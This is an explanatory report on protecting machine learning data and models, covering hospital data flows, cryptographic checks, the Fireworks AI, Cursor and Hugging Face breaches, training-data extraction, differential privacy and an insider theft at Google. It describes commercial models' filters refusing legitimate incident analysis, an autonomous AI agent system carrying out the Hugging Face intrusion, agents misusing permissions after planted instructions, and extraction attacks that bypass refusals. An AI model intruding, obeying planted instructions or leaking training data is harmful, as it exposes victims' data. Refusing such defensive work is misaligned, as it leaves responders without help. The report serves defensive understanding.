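# Protecting machine learning data from theft and tampering, and deployed models from replacement

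## What a machine learning system stores and who might attack it

A machine learning program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Given enough chest X-rays labelled with radiologists' diagnoses, for example, it adjusts a large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until its own diagnoses come close to theirs. An organisation that builds and runs a model has to protect the weights, the training data and the deployment data. Training data is everything used to set the weights, including labels and later corrections. Deployment data is whatever the running system receives, looks up, produces and stores.

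*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, uses the US intelligence community's definition of data security as protection from "unauthorized discovery, access, use, modification, and/or destruction". This covers both confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means that only people and programs with permission can read the data. Integrity means that nobody has changed the data without permission, and that its holder can verify this instead of presuming it.

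Copying a set of scans breaks confidentiality even if the originals stay intact, and swapping two labels breaks integrity even if the attacker learns nothing. In practice, an attacker can often do both with one credential, the password or access key that a person or program uses to prove its identity. In 2023, researchers at Lasso Security searched Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models and datasets, for access keys that people had left exposed. They found at least 1,500, which opened more than 700 business accounts, according to TechRadar's *Millions of Meta LLama AI platform users could be at risk*. Of these keys, 655, from 77 organisations including Meta, carried permission to write to the stored files, so anyone holding one could have copied a private model and also altered the original.

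Other keys give less access. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI left a key in public code on GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained language models, some apparently trained on SpaceX and Tesla data. The security firm GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. Anyone with the key could send questions to those models, but nothing in the article shows that they could have changed the models' weights.

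### One hospital's model, from scan to stored answer

NSA follows a six-stage lifecycle from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: planning, collecting data, building the model, verifying it, deploying it, and operating and monitoring it. One example is a hospital that trains a model to find disease on chest X-rays. Its stores can follow the layout that Arshad, Ardalan and colleagues designed for University Hospital Schleswig-Holstein in Germany (*Integrating an AI platform into clinical IT*, 2025). Their design traces the data closely but leaves explicit security rules to later work, so we have to infer from each step who needs to read a store and who needs to change it.

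Data collection starts from two patient-care systems, the electronic medical record and the image archive. Treating staff routinely read and add to both, and administrators can too. A data integration centre copies the material into its own repository. Once a committee has approved the project, the centre prepares a smaller research set in which codes replace names. The AI platform copies that set into a temporary store, where a researcher reviews it and selects the scans to keep. The researcher can therefore read the coded scans and decide what the model will learn from, but does not need access to the originals.

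Replacing patients' names with codes does not fully protect their privacy. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets* points out that medical images carry identifying details in the file header and in the picture itself, as text burned into the image or as the shape of a face. Someone usually also keeps a list that links the codes to patients. In *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, a study at Guy's and St Thomas' in London, the study lead stored that list separately from the scans.

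Radiologists label the coded scans by opening them in an annotation tool and marking what each one shows. The platform archives these labels with the research set. Radiologists need read access to the images and write access to the labels. Anyone else who can write to the labels can change what the model learns without altering the images.

During training, a program reads scans and labels, compares the model's guess for each scan with the label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The engineers who run the program can read everything it reads and change its code, its settings and the resulting weights. When they finish, the platform deletes its temporary copy of the scans, but the research set stays at the integration centre.

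The finished weights go into the model registry, the store from which the hospital's systems fetch the approved version. In the Schleswig-Holstein design, a model is stored there permanently only after it passes a technical evaluation and then a medical one, which covers the rules for medical devices. Engineers need write access to the registry, but the clinical system only needs to read from it. An attacker with write access could replace the approved model with an altered one (model replacement), and the hospital would then use the altered model to assess every later patient.

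Deployment begins when a clinician uses the medical record system to request verdicts on a batch of X-rays. The platform copies the batch into its temporary store, loads the weights from the registry into memory, computes the verdicts and sends them to the medical record and the integration centre. At this stage, each verdict must stay linked to its patient, since it is useless in the wrong record. Clinicians can read the stored queries and verdicts, the platform can write them, and administrators at either end can do both. If the hospital later feeds this data or the clinicians' corrections back into the model, they become training data, and NSA asks that they meet the same security standards as other training data.

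Everything in that design stays on the hospital's premises. But many hospitals buy their models, and the vendor may then be able to read the data too. In the London study, the vendor's software analysed the anonymised scans in the cloud. Cairns, Riley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* how Leeds Teaching Hospitals tests vendors' products on site. At Leeds, only researchers with governance training and valid approvals can extract de-identified scans, and a company that asks for a dataset goes through a data protection assessment.

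### Hashes, signatures and keys

A stored model is mostly a long file of numbers called weights. Suppose a toy model with a single weight of 2 multiplies the width of a shadow on the lung, in millimetres, by that weight and raises an alarm if the result is above 10. A 6 mm shadow gives 12, which raises the alarm. If somebody changes the weight to 1, the same shadow gives 6 and raises no alarm. In a file with millions of weights, nobody would notice this change by reading through it.

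A cryptographic hash reveals whether a file has changed. It is a short value that a public formula computes from the file's contents. The same contents always give the same value, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a different file that matches it. For a file containing only the character 2, the widely used formula SHA-256 gives a 64-character value beginning d4735e3a. If the 2 is changed to a 1, the value begins 6b86b273. A hospital that recorded the original value when it approved a model can recompute it before loading the file to check for changes. The hash doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters to patients.

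An attacker who can write to the registry may also be able to overwrite the recorded hash. A digital signature addresses this weakness by using two linked keys, a private key that the approver keeps secret and a public key that anyone may hold. The approver's software computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. An altered file fails the check, and the attacker cannot produce a new signature without the private key. NSA wants organisations to sign their original datasets and each person who revises the data to sign the revision.

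Checking a file's hash or signature doesn't help if the file was already bad when its publisher hashed or signed it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) released with partner agencies abroad, says that such checks on a dataset confirm only that the copy matches the source.

Encryption hides a file's contents, which hashes and signatures do not. It scrambles the file using a secret value, the encryption key, so that only someone with the key can recover the original. A thief who copies the scrambled file can't read the scans in it unless they also copy the key.

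### What differs from ordinary software

Many of the threats to machine learning data would also apply to a payroll system. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, Sherman (2025) argues against treating everything about AI data as new, because access controls, monitoring and encryption already address many of the risks, though many organisations may still not have put them in place. He identifies two problems that these controls handle poorly: data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data so that the model misbehaves, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours activated by a trigger in the input.

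Ordinary software also copies data, but machine learning copies much more of it. In the Schleswig-Holstein design, a single X-ray is stored in the image archive, the integration centre's repository, the research set and a temporary store before training begins, so a hospital that secures only the archive protects one store of four. Developers of a diagnostic model also need real patient records, which developers of ordinary software can mostly work without. NCSC-NZ adds that organisations often hold training data in a single place for speed and keep it for future retraining, so one of the copies tends to be large, sensitive and long-lived.

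Deleting every copy of the training data may still not be enough, because a model can retain traces of it. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, measured this on chest X-ray models. They fitted small diagnostic classifiers on top of existing image models, 200 for each configuration, each trained on a random half of the patients. They then tried to infer whether a scan had been in a classifier's training half from how strongly the classifier favoured the scan's correct labels. They scored this attack by AUC, the chance that it ranks a scan from the training set above one from outside, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one of the underlying models, the attack reached 0.694 against the simplest classifier and 0.907 against a larger one, although the two classifiers were about equally good at diagnosis (0.772 and 0.766 on a similar scale). A hospital therefore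 cannot judge how much a model leaks from how accurately it diagnoses.

These figures come from an audit, and a real attacker would start with less than Askari and Golnari, who had the scans, the labels and 200 sibling models with known membership to calibrate against. On a second dataset the larger classifier leaked less, at 0.810. The leak also reveals only that a patient was in the training set, though that can still do harm. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, observe that membership in a cohort of people with a given condition can reveal the condition. Small hospital cohorts add to the risk because models trained on them often memorise heavily, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026).

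Models that generate images can reveal much more. *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024) found copies of patients' scans in the output of image generators across several organs and types of scan. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) cites a later evaluation in which generators had memorised over 37 per cent of patient records. That rate does not apply to the hospital's X-ray model, which returns a diagnosis rather than an image. Tonekaboni and colleagues also concede that an ordinary data breach is often a simpler way to steal records.

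Changes to a model are also harder to review than changes to source code. When a programmer edits code, a colleague can compare the old and new versions line by line and ask why a threshold moved from 10 to 20. A model's weights are numbers that mean nothing individually to a reader, and legitimate retraining can change nearly all of them. NCSC-NZ warns that malicious changes to a model can be hard to detect before testing, and that attackers can hide pieces of conventional malware among the weights, which antivirus software may not scan.

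### Who attacks, and from where they start

What an attacker wants is often hard to know in advance, so it is more useful to ask what access the attacker already has.

Criminals generally start with no access. They look for a leaked key, a reused password or an unpatched flaw, and hospitals have had many such weaknesses. *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes imaging networks as frequent targets of ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, and notes that attackers have exploited flaws in image archives. A competitor may already have a lawful account as a paying customer. The account provides the model's answers, but the weights and the labelled scans behind them are more valuable because they would let a rival reproduce the product without years of work.

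States can start with the same access as a criminal or a customer, but they have more time and money, enough to break into a supplier first or recruit an employee. Their aims can also differ. Sherman mentions stealing data to understand how a model behaves and then attack it.

Insiders already have a working login, so there is no break-in to detect. In the hospital, a radiologist who labels scans can read thousands of them and write the answers the model learns from, and an engineer can copy the weights or publish new ones. The NSA tells organisations to guard data against insiders from the moment it enters their systems.

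Anyone who compromises a supplier gains whatever access the customer granted it. The hospital is exposed both when it sends scans to a labelling contractor or cloud host, which can lose them, and when it loads models and datasets made by others, which may arrive already altered. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that in 2026 someone misused internal credentials at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, to reach some customers' datasets and unfinished models.

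Autonomous AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools, are hard to place in this scheme. Sherman leaves them out of his analysis because their permissions and partial autonomy add complexity. An agent run by an outsider starts with the outsider's access. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* tests agents as auditors of clinical systems, and a thief could also use an agent that can find leaks for a hospital. The hospital's own agent has an insider's permissions if staff let it read patient records and update the registry. It may misuse those permissions because it malfunctions or because somebody planted instructions in a document it reads.

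## How training and deployment data are stolen

A thief can copy data from where an organisation stores it, or recover parts of it by querying a model trained on it. Copying yields far more data and often requires only a working credential. In October 2026, intruders broke into Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, twice, and its customers Uber, Notion and Cursor all lost data.

### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

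Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). They use it to run openly published models, and some also store their own datasets and unfinished models there, so a single break-in can expose many companies.

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that an outsider was using its internal credentials. Uber later wrote to its drivers that the credentials belonged to an employee of the provider, according to TechRadar. The breach began with environment variables in a limited number of customer accounts, where they were used for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and developers often keep passwords and access keys in them.

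Fireworks at first reported no evidence that the intruder had reached models, training data or customers' queries. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) still reported this on 7 November. Two days later, Fireworks revised its bulletin to say that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, access keys, datasets and incomplete models. Uber had established by 13 October that the intruder had reached its drivers' personal information, so the public bulletin appears to have understated the loss for almost four weeks.

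The other breach came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The provider suffered an incident on 23 October. The next day, an intruder used the provider to reach the machines and ran a program on them that exposed more customers' data. Fireworks says it detected this breach the same day. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the intruder took tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

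The intruders also obtained some customers' model weights. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* lists weights and datasets among the losses in the revised bulletin but does not specify which of the two breaches exposed them. TechRadar quotes wording that attributes the loss of "datasets, and incomplete models" to the credential breach. It remains unclear whether the cloud breach also exposed weights.

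Fireworks blames a criminal group that wanted to sell access to language models. In this kind of theft, known as LLMjacking, the thief uses or resells a victim's key, and the victim pays for the computing. The security firm Wiz traced two keys stolen in this wave of attacks, which hit at least 14 platforms between October and early November. Someone tested each key within 30 minutes of its theft. Heavy use of one key began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. Use of the two keys cost over $100,000 in total at list prices. Wiz found no flaw common to all the platforms and too little evidence to blame one group for every intrusion.

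The thieves may have been after the keys and taken the customer data as a by-product, which is how TechRadar interprets the theft from Uber. Victims still have to deal with both losses. Fireworks warned its customers that even if they delete the stored copy of a key, the key stays valid until they revoke it with the company that issued it.

### What Uber and Notion lost

Hackers stole Uber's data in the credential breach. Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* summarises the notice that Uber filed with California's attorney general. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October that hackers had stolen internal credentials and used them to enter Uber's account. On 13 October, ten days before the cloud provider's incident, Uber confirmed that its data had been accessed, so the cloud breach could not have been the cause.

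The thieves took names, addresses, dates of birth and driving licence numbers. Early reports counted 7,870 affected drivers because only three states had published figures. UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers* says Uber later told Oregon's attorney general that it had informed 149,346 people. Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access to its Fireworks environment, but Fireworks' own credentials did not trigger them. Whittaker's *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Fireworks "had access to some Uber data". The spokesperson referred further questions to Fireworks, which leaves unexplained why a company that hosts models needed licence numbers.

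Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, most likely lost its data in the cloud breach, though published accounts disagree. UA.News' *Fireworks AI cyberattack exposed Notion customer chats* relays a TechCrunch report that the attacker reached Fireworks' development system through the cloud provider. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, also links the chats to the cloud breach. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* instead attributes the loss to internal credentials and environment variables, but that wording closely matches Fireworks' first description of the credential breach. The timing also points to the cloud breach. Fireworks warned Uber three days after discovering the credential breach but did not contact Notion until 2 November, nine days after the intruder reached the development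 machines.

A customer can be slow to learn what data a supplier has lost. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) sets out Notion's own chronology of a breach at its supplier Fireworks. On 2 November the data looked like synthetic test material. The next day Notion disconnected from Fireworks and deleted everything it had stored there, but this could not remove copies the intruder had already made. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruder might have reached real customer data, and two days later it confirmed that the files included transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI assistant.

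The transcripts came from fewer than 1 per cent of Notion's workspaces. Notion had sent them to Fireworks as part of Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their staff use the assistant. Most had no author's name or workspace attached, but they still contained what people had typed. Notion found working access keys in affected messages and revoked them on 11 November.

Notion says that its contract barred Fireworks from retaining its data, so Fireworks should not have had the transcripts. HeadTopics' *Notion AIデータ漏洩で法人向けZDRプランでもリスク* reports that the Fireworks service Notion used had kept the data anyway. Fireworks says that it found no impact on its services for running models, which by default keep nothing, but it has not explained how the service Notion used fits that description. Notion has since started checking whether its other AI suppliers keep as little data as they promise.

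### From a stolen key to a tampered extension at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, had given Fireworks AI an access key to a storage area where the two companies shared data for training and running models. An attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied the data stored there. Cursor published its account of the attack on 13 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026).

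It held records of agent sessions, mostly from 2025, from users who had not switched on Cursor's Privacy Mode and whose sessions could therefore be used as training data. Reusing this deployment data for training had put a copy within a supplier's reach. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports Cursor's figures that the records covered fewer than 0.05 per cent of users and exposed the access credentials of fewer than 0.01 per cent of customers.

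The key only allowed the attacker to read data, but some of the credentials in the sessions gave access to Cursor's online business tools. There the attacker found archived source code, customer support records, summaries of agent conversations and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team. After its monitoring detected unusual activity, Cursor cancelled the Fireworks key, replaced exposed credentials and shut down some internal services. By then the attacker had a credential that could publish extensions, the add-ons that users install in their editor.

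On 29 October the attacker used the stolen credential to put altered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, into the store of files that Cursor's extension marketplace serves to users. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, quotes Cursor as saying that the altered version was available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time. At most 5,000 users received it.

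The altered extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to each programmer's computer. It also reported the names of settings that looked like passwords or keys, though not their values, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports that, according to Cursor, a necessary step would have failed on most machines because it required administrator rights. Where the step succeeded, uninstalling the extension did not end the access. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security pointed out that checking the publisher's name would not have protected users, because the listing was the official one.

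Cursor says that the attacker did not reach customers' code repositories, Privacy Mode users, its production systems or the Cursor application. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that Cursor last saw malicious activity on 1 November.

It is less clear which Fireworks breach exposed Cursor's key. Published summaries of Cursor's report do not give a date for the key's theft, and both breaches happened before 29 October. The credential breach seems more likely, because it is known to have exposed customers' access keys and because it gave the attacker three weeks to copy the sessions, search them and work through Cursor's tools. But an attacker with automated tools could have done this in the five days after the cloud breach, and Bloomberg reported that Fireworks was working with Cursor on the consequences of the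 cloud breach.

### A dataset that ran code at Hugging Face

An intruder can also get in by uploading a dataset. Some datasets come with a small program that loads them, and others have configuration files with template fields that the processing software may evaluate as instructions. If a service runs either without isolating it, whoever made the dataset can run commands on the service's computers.

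Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an intruder exploited both weaknesses in July 2026. Hugging Face ran a malicious dataset through its processing pipeline, and code in the dataset ran on one of the pipeline's machines. The intruder then gained wider control of the machine, collected credentials for cloud services and internal computer clusters, and moved into several clusters over a weekend. An autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion. OpenAI (2026) has acknowledged that the system used OpenAI models, which it was evaluating at the time.

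The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. Hugging Face disclosed this access but did not specify how much the intruder copied. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and it found its own software packages clean. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data.

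In response, Hugging Face removed the two ways a dataset could run code, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters accept. It also advised users to replace their access tokens.

The investigation itself risked exposing stolen credentials to an outside company. Hugging Face wanted to use language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, and some of the records referred to those credentials. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an openly published model, on its own computers, which also kept the credentials within the company.

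Other thieves steal models and data to demand money. Google's analysts saw several extortion cases between April and June 2026 in which attackers took models, prompts, source code and research and threatened to publish them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The victims included healthcare and pharmaceutical organisations. The French model developer Mistral also suffered a theft that May. Google separately saw a Chinese state group seeking unpublished AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America.

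### Recovering training data from a model's answers

A customer can learn something about the training data without a stolen credential, by querying the model. A language model generates text by estimating how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights so that the token that came next in the training text becomes more likely. Most of the improvement comes from learning general patterns of grammar and meaning, but no pattern predicts a stranger's phone number, so the model can reduce its error on the number only by memorising the digits.

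A model that was not trained on a particular ten-digit number gives each correct digit a probability of about 0.1, so it would generate the whole number about once in ten billion attempts. If memorisation raises the probability of each digit to 0.9, the model generates the whole number in about 35 per cent of attempts (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, extracted training data from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on public web pages. They generated 600,000 passages with the model and looked for those to which it assigned unusually high probability. Dull text, such as one phrase repeated many times, also gets high probability, so they compared the model's probability with other measures, including the probability a smaller model assigned to the same passage. If only the larger model rates a passage as likely, it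 may have memorised it. Of the 1,800 candidates they checked, 604 came from the training data, and some of these contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that the extra training that makes chatbots answer questions instead of continuing web pages had hidden memorised text without removing it, so chatbots were more exposed than they had seemed. A strange, repetitive request made ChatGPT depart from its usual behaviour and produce passages from its training data. With about $200 of queries, the team recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, which they confirmed by matching long strings against a large collection of web text. Almost 17 per cent of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details.

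More recent experiments have recovered whole books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) used the models' weights to calculate the exact probability that a model would continue a passage word for word. The largest models had not memorised most of the books tested, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel.

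In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used only the access an ordinary customer has. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and measured how much of the book it reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches. For the first Harry Potter novel, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 per cent and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 per cent, though the researchers did not try to bypass either model's safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 per cent after they bypassed its refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 needed many more attempts and stopped after 4 per cent. All four models date from 2025, so the percentages do not describe their successors.

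They are also a poor guide to the risk for a patient whose record appears once in a training set, because the web contains many copies of a famous novel and repetition makes memorisation much more likely. Even in 2021, Carlini and colleagues found that the largest version of GPT-2 could reproduce web addresses that appeared at least 33 times in a single training document. The most exposed data is therefore secret data that is repeated, such as an access key that turns up in one coding session after another. A model trained on sessions like those stolen from Cursor could plausibly memorise such a key. Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates and searching for keys before training.

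### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference has the narrower aim of finding out whether a developer trained a model on a record the attacker already has, such as a scan or a paragraph. Askari and Golnari's audit of chest X-ray classifiers is one example. An attacker can train several comparison models, some with the record and some without, and compare the two groups' outputs for it. Suppose models trained without a certain scan give its correct label a probability of around 0.7, while models trained with it give around 0.9. If the model under attack gives 0.88, the scan was probably in its training data.

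This is difficult with large language models, because one passage is a tiny part of the training text and training may pass over it only once. The comparison models are also expensive to train. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) still trained many of them, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights each, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Their attack did better than guessing, but in realistic settings its AUC stayed below 0.7, compared with as much as 0.907 for the X-ray classifiers.

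Even a good average success rate can mislead, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. When Hayes and colleagues repeated the training with different random choices, the attack's results for many individual passages changed so often that they were no better than chance. An attacker who wants to prove that one particular document was in the training data therefore has weak evidence. This is less reassuring for a hospital, because training on its small datasets passes over each scan many times.

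### Differential privacy

Removing names and duplicates from training data makes leaks less likely, but it sets no limit on what a determined attacker could learn. Differential privacy sets a limit by requiring a training method that would produce nearly the same distribution of models whether or not any one record was in the data.

Let M be a training method that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The method is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every such pair and every set S of possible results

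P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) in S] + δ.

For example, S could be all the trained models that correctly complete a certain patient's phone number. Including the patient's record can raise the probability of producing such a model by a factor of at most e^ε, plus the small amount δ. The same limit applies with D and D′ exchanged, so removing a record cannot change the probabilities by more than this either. The term δ covers rare outcomes in which the limit on the ratio fails. It must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because otherwise a method that published each record with probability δ could satisfy the definition.

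The parameter ε is called the privacy budget. The permitted ratio is e^ε, so it rises steeply as ε increases, from about 7.4 at ε = 2 to about 2,981 at ε = 8. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a patient's record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, the most revealing result could raise that to at most about 7 per cent with ε = 2, and about 97 per cent with ε = 8. If the attacker starts at 50 per cent, the limits are about 88 per cent and 99.97 per cent.

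A budget of 8 therefore provides a very weak formal guarantee. It may still help in practice, because the definition assumes an attacker who knows every other record and gets the most revealing result possible, and real attackers usually learn much less. But the evidence for this practical protection comes from tests of known attacks, and a better attack could defeat it.

Developers usually meet the definition by changing each training step. Normally, a program calculates how each example in a batch would adjust the weights, then applies the average. Private training first shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, which limits how much an unusual record can change the weights. It then adds enough random noise to hide any single example's contribution. The noise also hides part of what the model should learn. Larger batches can make up for some of this loss, but they require more computation.

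Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a privacy budget (ε) of at most 2.0, with δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. To test for memorisation, Google gave the model 50 tokens from a training document and checked whether it produced the next 50. The test detected no memorisation.

VaultGemma was less accurate than Gemma 3 1B, Google's ordinary model of similar size. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma answered about 11 per cent of the questions correctly and Gemma 3 1B about 40 per cent. On HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible ending to a short description and where guessing gives 25 per cent, they scored about 39 and 62 per cent. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing gives 50 per cent, they scored 68 and 74 per cent. Google compares VaultGemma's overall performance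 to that of GPT-2, from 2019. The two Gemma models also differ in their training data and methods, so privacy does not account for the whole gap. Still, private training can be expected to harm factual recall most, because many facts appear in only a few documents and the method limits what the model can learn from each.

The differential privacy guarantee covers only what the finished model reveals, so it would not have protected the Uber and Notion files that thieves copied from storage. Its strength also depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. If four sequences contain the same patient's details, the privacy budget for that patient rises from 2 to 8, and the permitted ratio rises from 7.4 to 2,981.

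## Insider misuse and limits on access

The intruders who took data from Fireworks AI and Cursor needed a stolen key, but an insider is someone who misuses access they legitimately have. Insiders therefore pass passwords, two-factor login and network barriers, which check who someone is and whether they may enter. Software can seldom determine why a person wants the data. An engineer who opens a design document to fix a fault sends the server the same request as one who opens it to help a future employer.

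Insiders can misuse access by copying data out, reading it without a work reason, or altering data or a training run. Software can inspect or block files as they cross a boundary, such as the edge of the company's network. Blocking uploads does not prevent an insider from reading data without a work reason, because no file has to cross that boundary. An insider who alters a training run may not need to copy or even read anything confidential, and the damage affects everyone who relies on the resulting model.

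Reading data without a reason is the easiest of these misuses to overlook. In a 2023 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had given every employee and hundreds of contractors full access to customers' videos. It alleged that one employee had watched thousands of recordings from female customers' cameras, some of them in bedrooms and bathrooms, until a colleague noticed, and that Ring had used videos to train algorithms without customers' consent. A hospital that opens its whole image archive to everyone working on a model runs the same risk of staff looking at images they have no reason to see.

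### How Linwei Ding copied Google's files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The trade secrets in these files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. They did not include training data or model weights.

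He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files, and uploaded the PDFs from Google's network. This method would have worked for any text or image that an engineer can open. He uploaded 129 files on the first day, according to The Wire China, which reported on the trial. Prosecutors eventually counted over 1,200 documents with more than 14,000 pages, and argued that 105 of the documents were trade secrets. Some news reports give a figure of 500 files, which matches the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), but prosecutors later expanded that indictment.

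Google had several controls that should have made this difficult. It logged file transfers, restricted sensitive documents to employees whose duties related to them, and limited network access for staff travelling to China. It also compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges, and a mismatch was supposed to alert the security team.

Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that the company's monitoring software relied on details such as a document's author and the folder it came from. Copying the text into Notes removed those details, so the software was less likely to flag the upload. The software also had to find a few files among the about six million uploads and downloads that Google's systems recorded each day, or roughly two billion over the period of Ding's copying if the rate was constant.

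The location check also failed in December 2023, when Ding was in China and an intern scanned his badge at a Google building on three days at his request. The Wire China reports that Google did not flag the mismatch between the badge scans and his laptop's location. The intern testified that Ding had not told her he was raising money for his own company, and that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google began requiring them to return to the office.

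Google did notice one set of uploads, the 66 files that Ding sent to a second personal account on 2 December. Some contained information about employees, which made the company suspect that he planned to leave and recruit colleagues. When an investigator called him on 8 December, Ding said that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential material, and the investigator closed the case. Google's records already contained evidence of the earlier uploads, but nobody found it at the time.

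Ding still had the files in his first personal account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer within two weeks of his resignation on 26 December, and therefore after signing the statement. Google found out only when someone outside the company reported that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. Investigators then searched his network history and found the year of uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier. The next section covers how a company can search such records sooner.

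### The verdict, the sentence and the appeal

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports. Espionage required proof that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the judge found insufficient evidence of this between May 2022 and April 2023, when Ding copied the files. Ding applied to a government talent programme and met with state-owned companies only later in 2023.

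The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 1 September 2026, Judge Chhabria sentenced him to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for what Ding had done. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

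The extent of the harm to Google is less certain. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, and a defence expert thought it very implausible that someone could rebuild even part of Google's system from the 105 documents. But Ding had told investors that his company would copy and improve on Google's platform. This uncertainty matters less for judging the controls, because Google could not regain exclusive possession of the files once they were in his account.

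### The alleged sabotage at ByteDance

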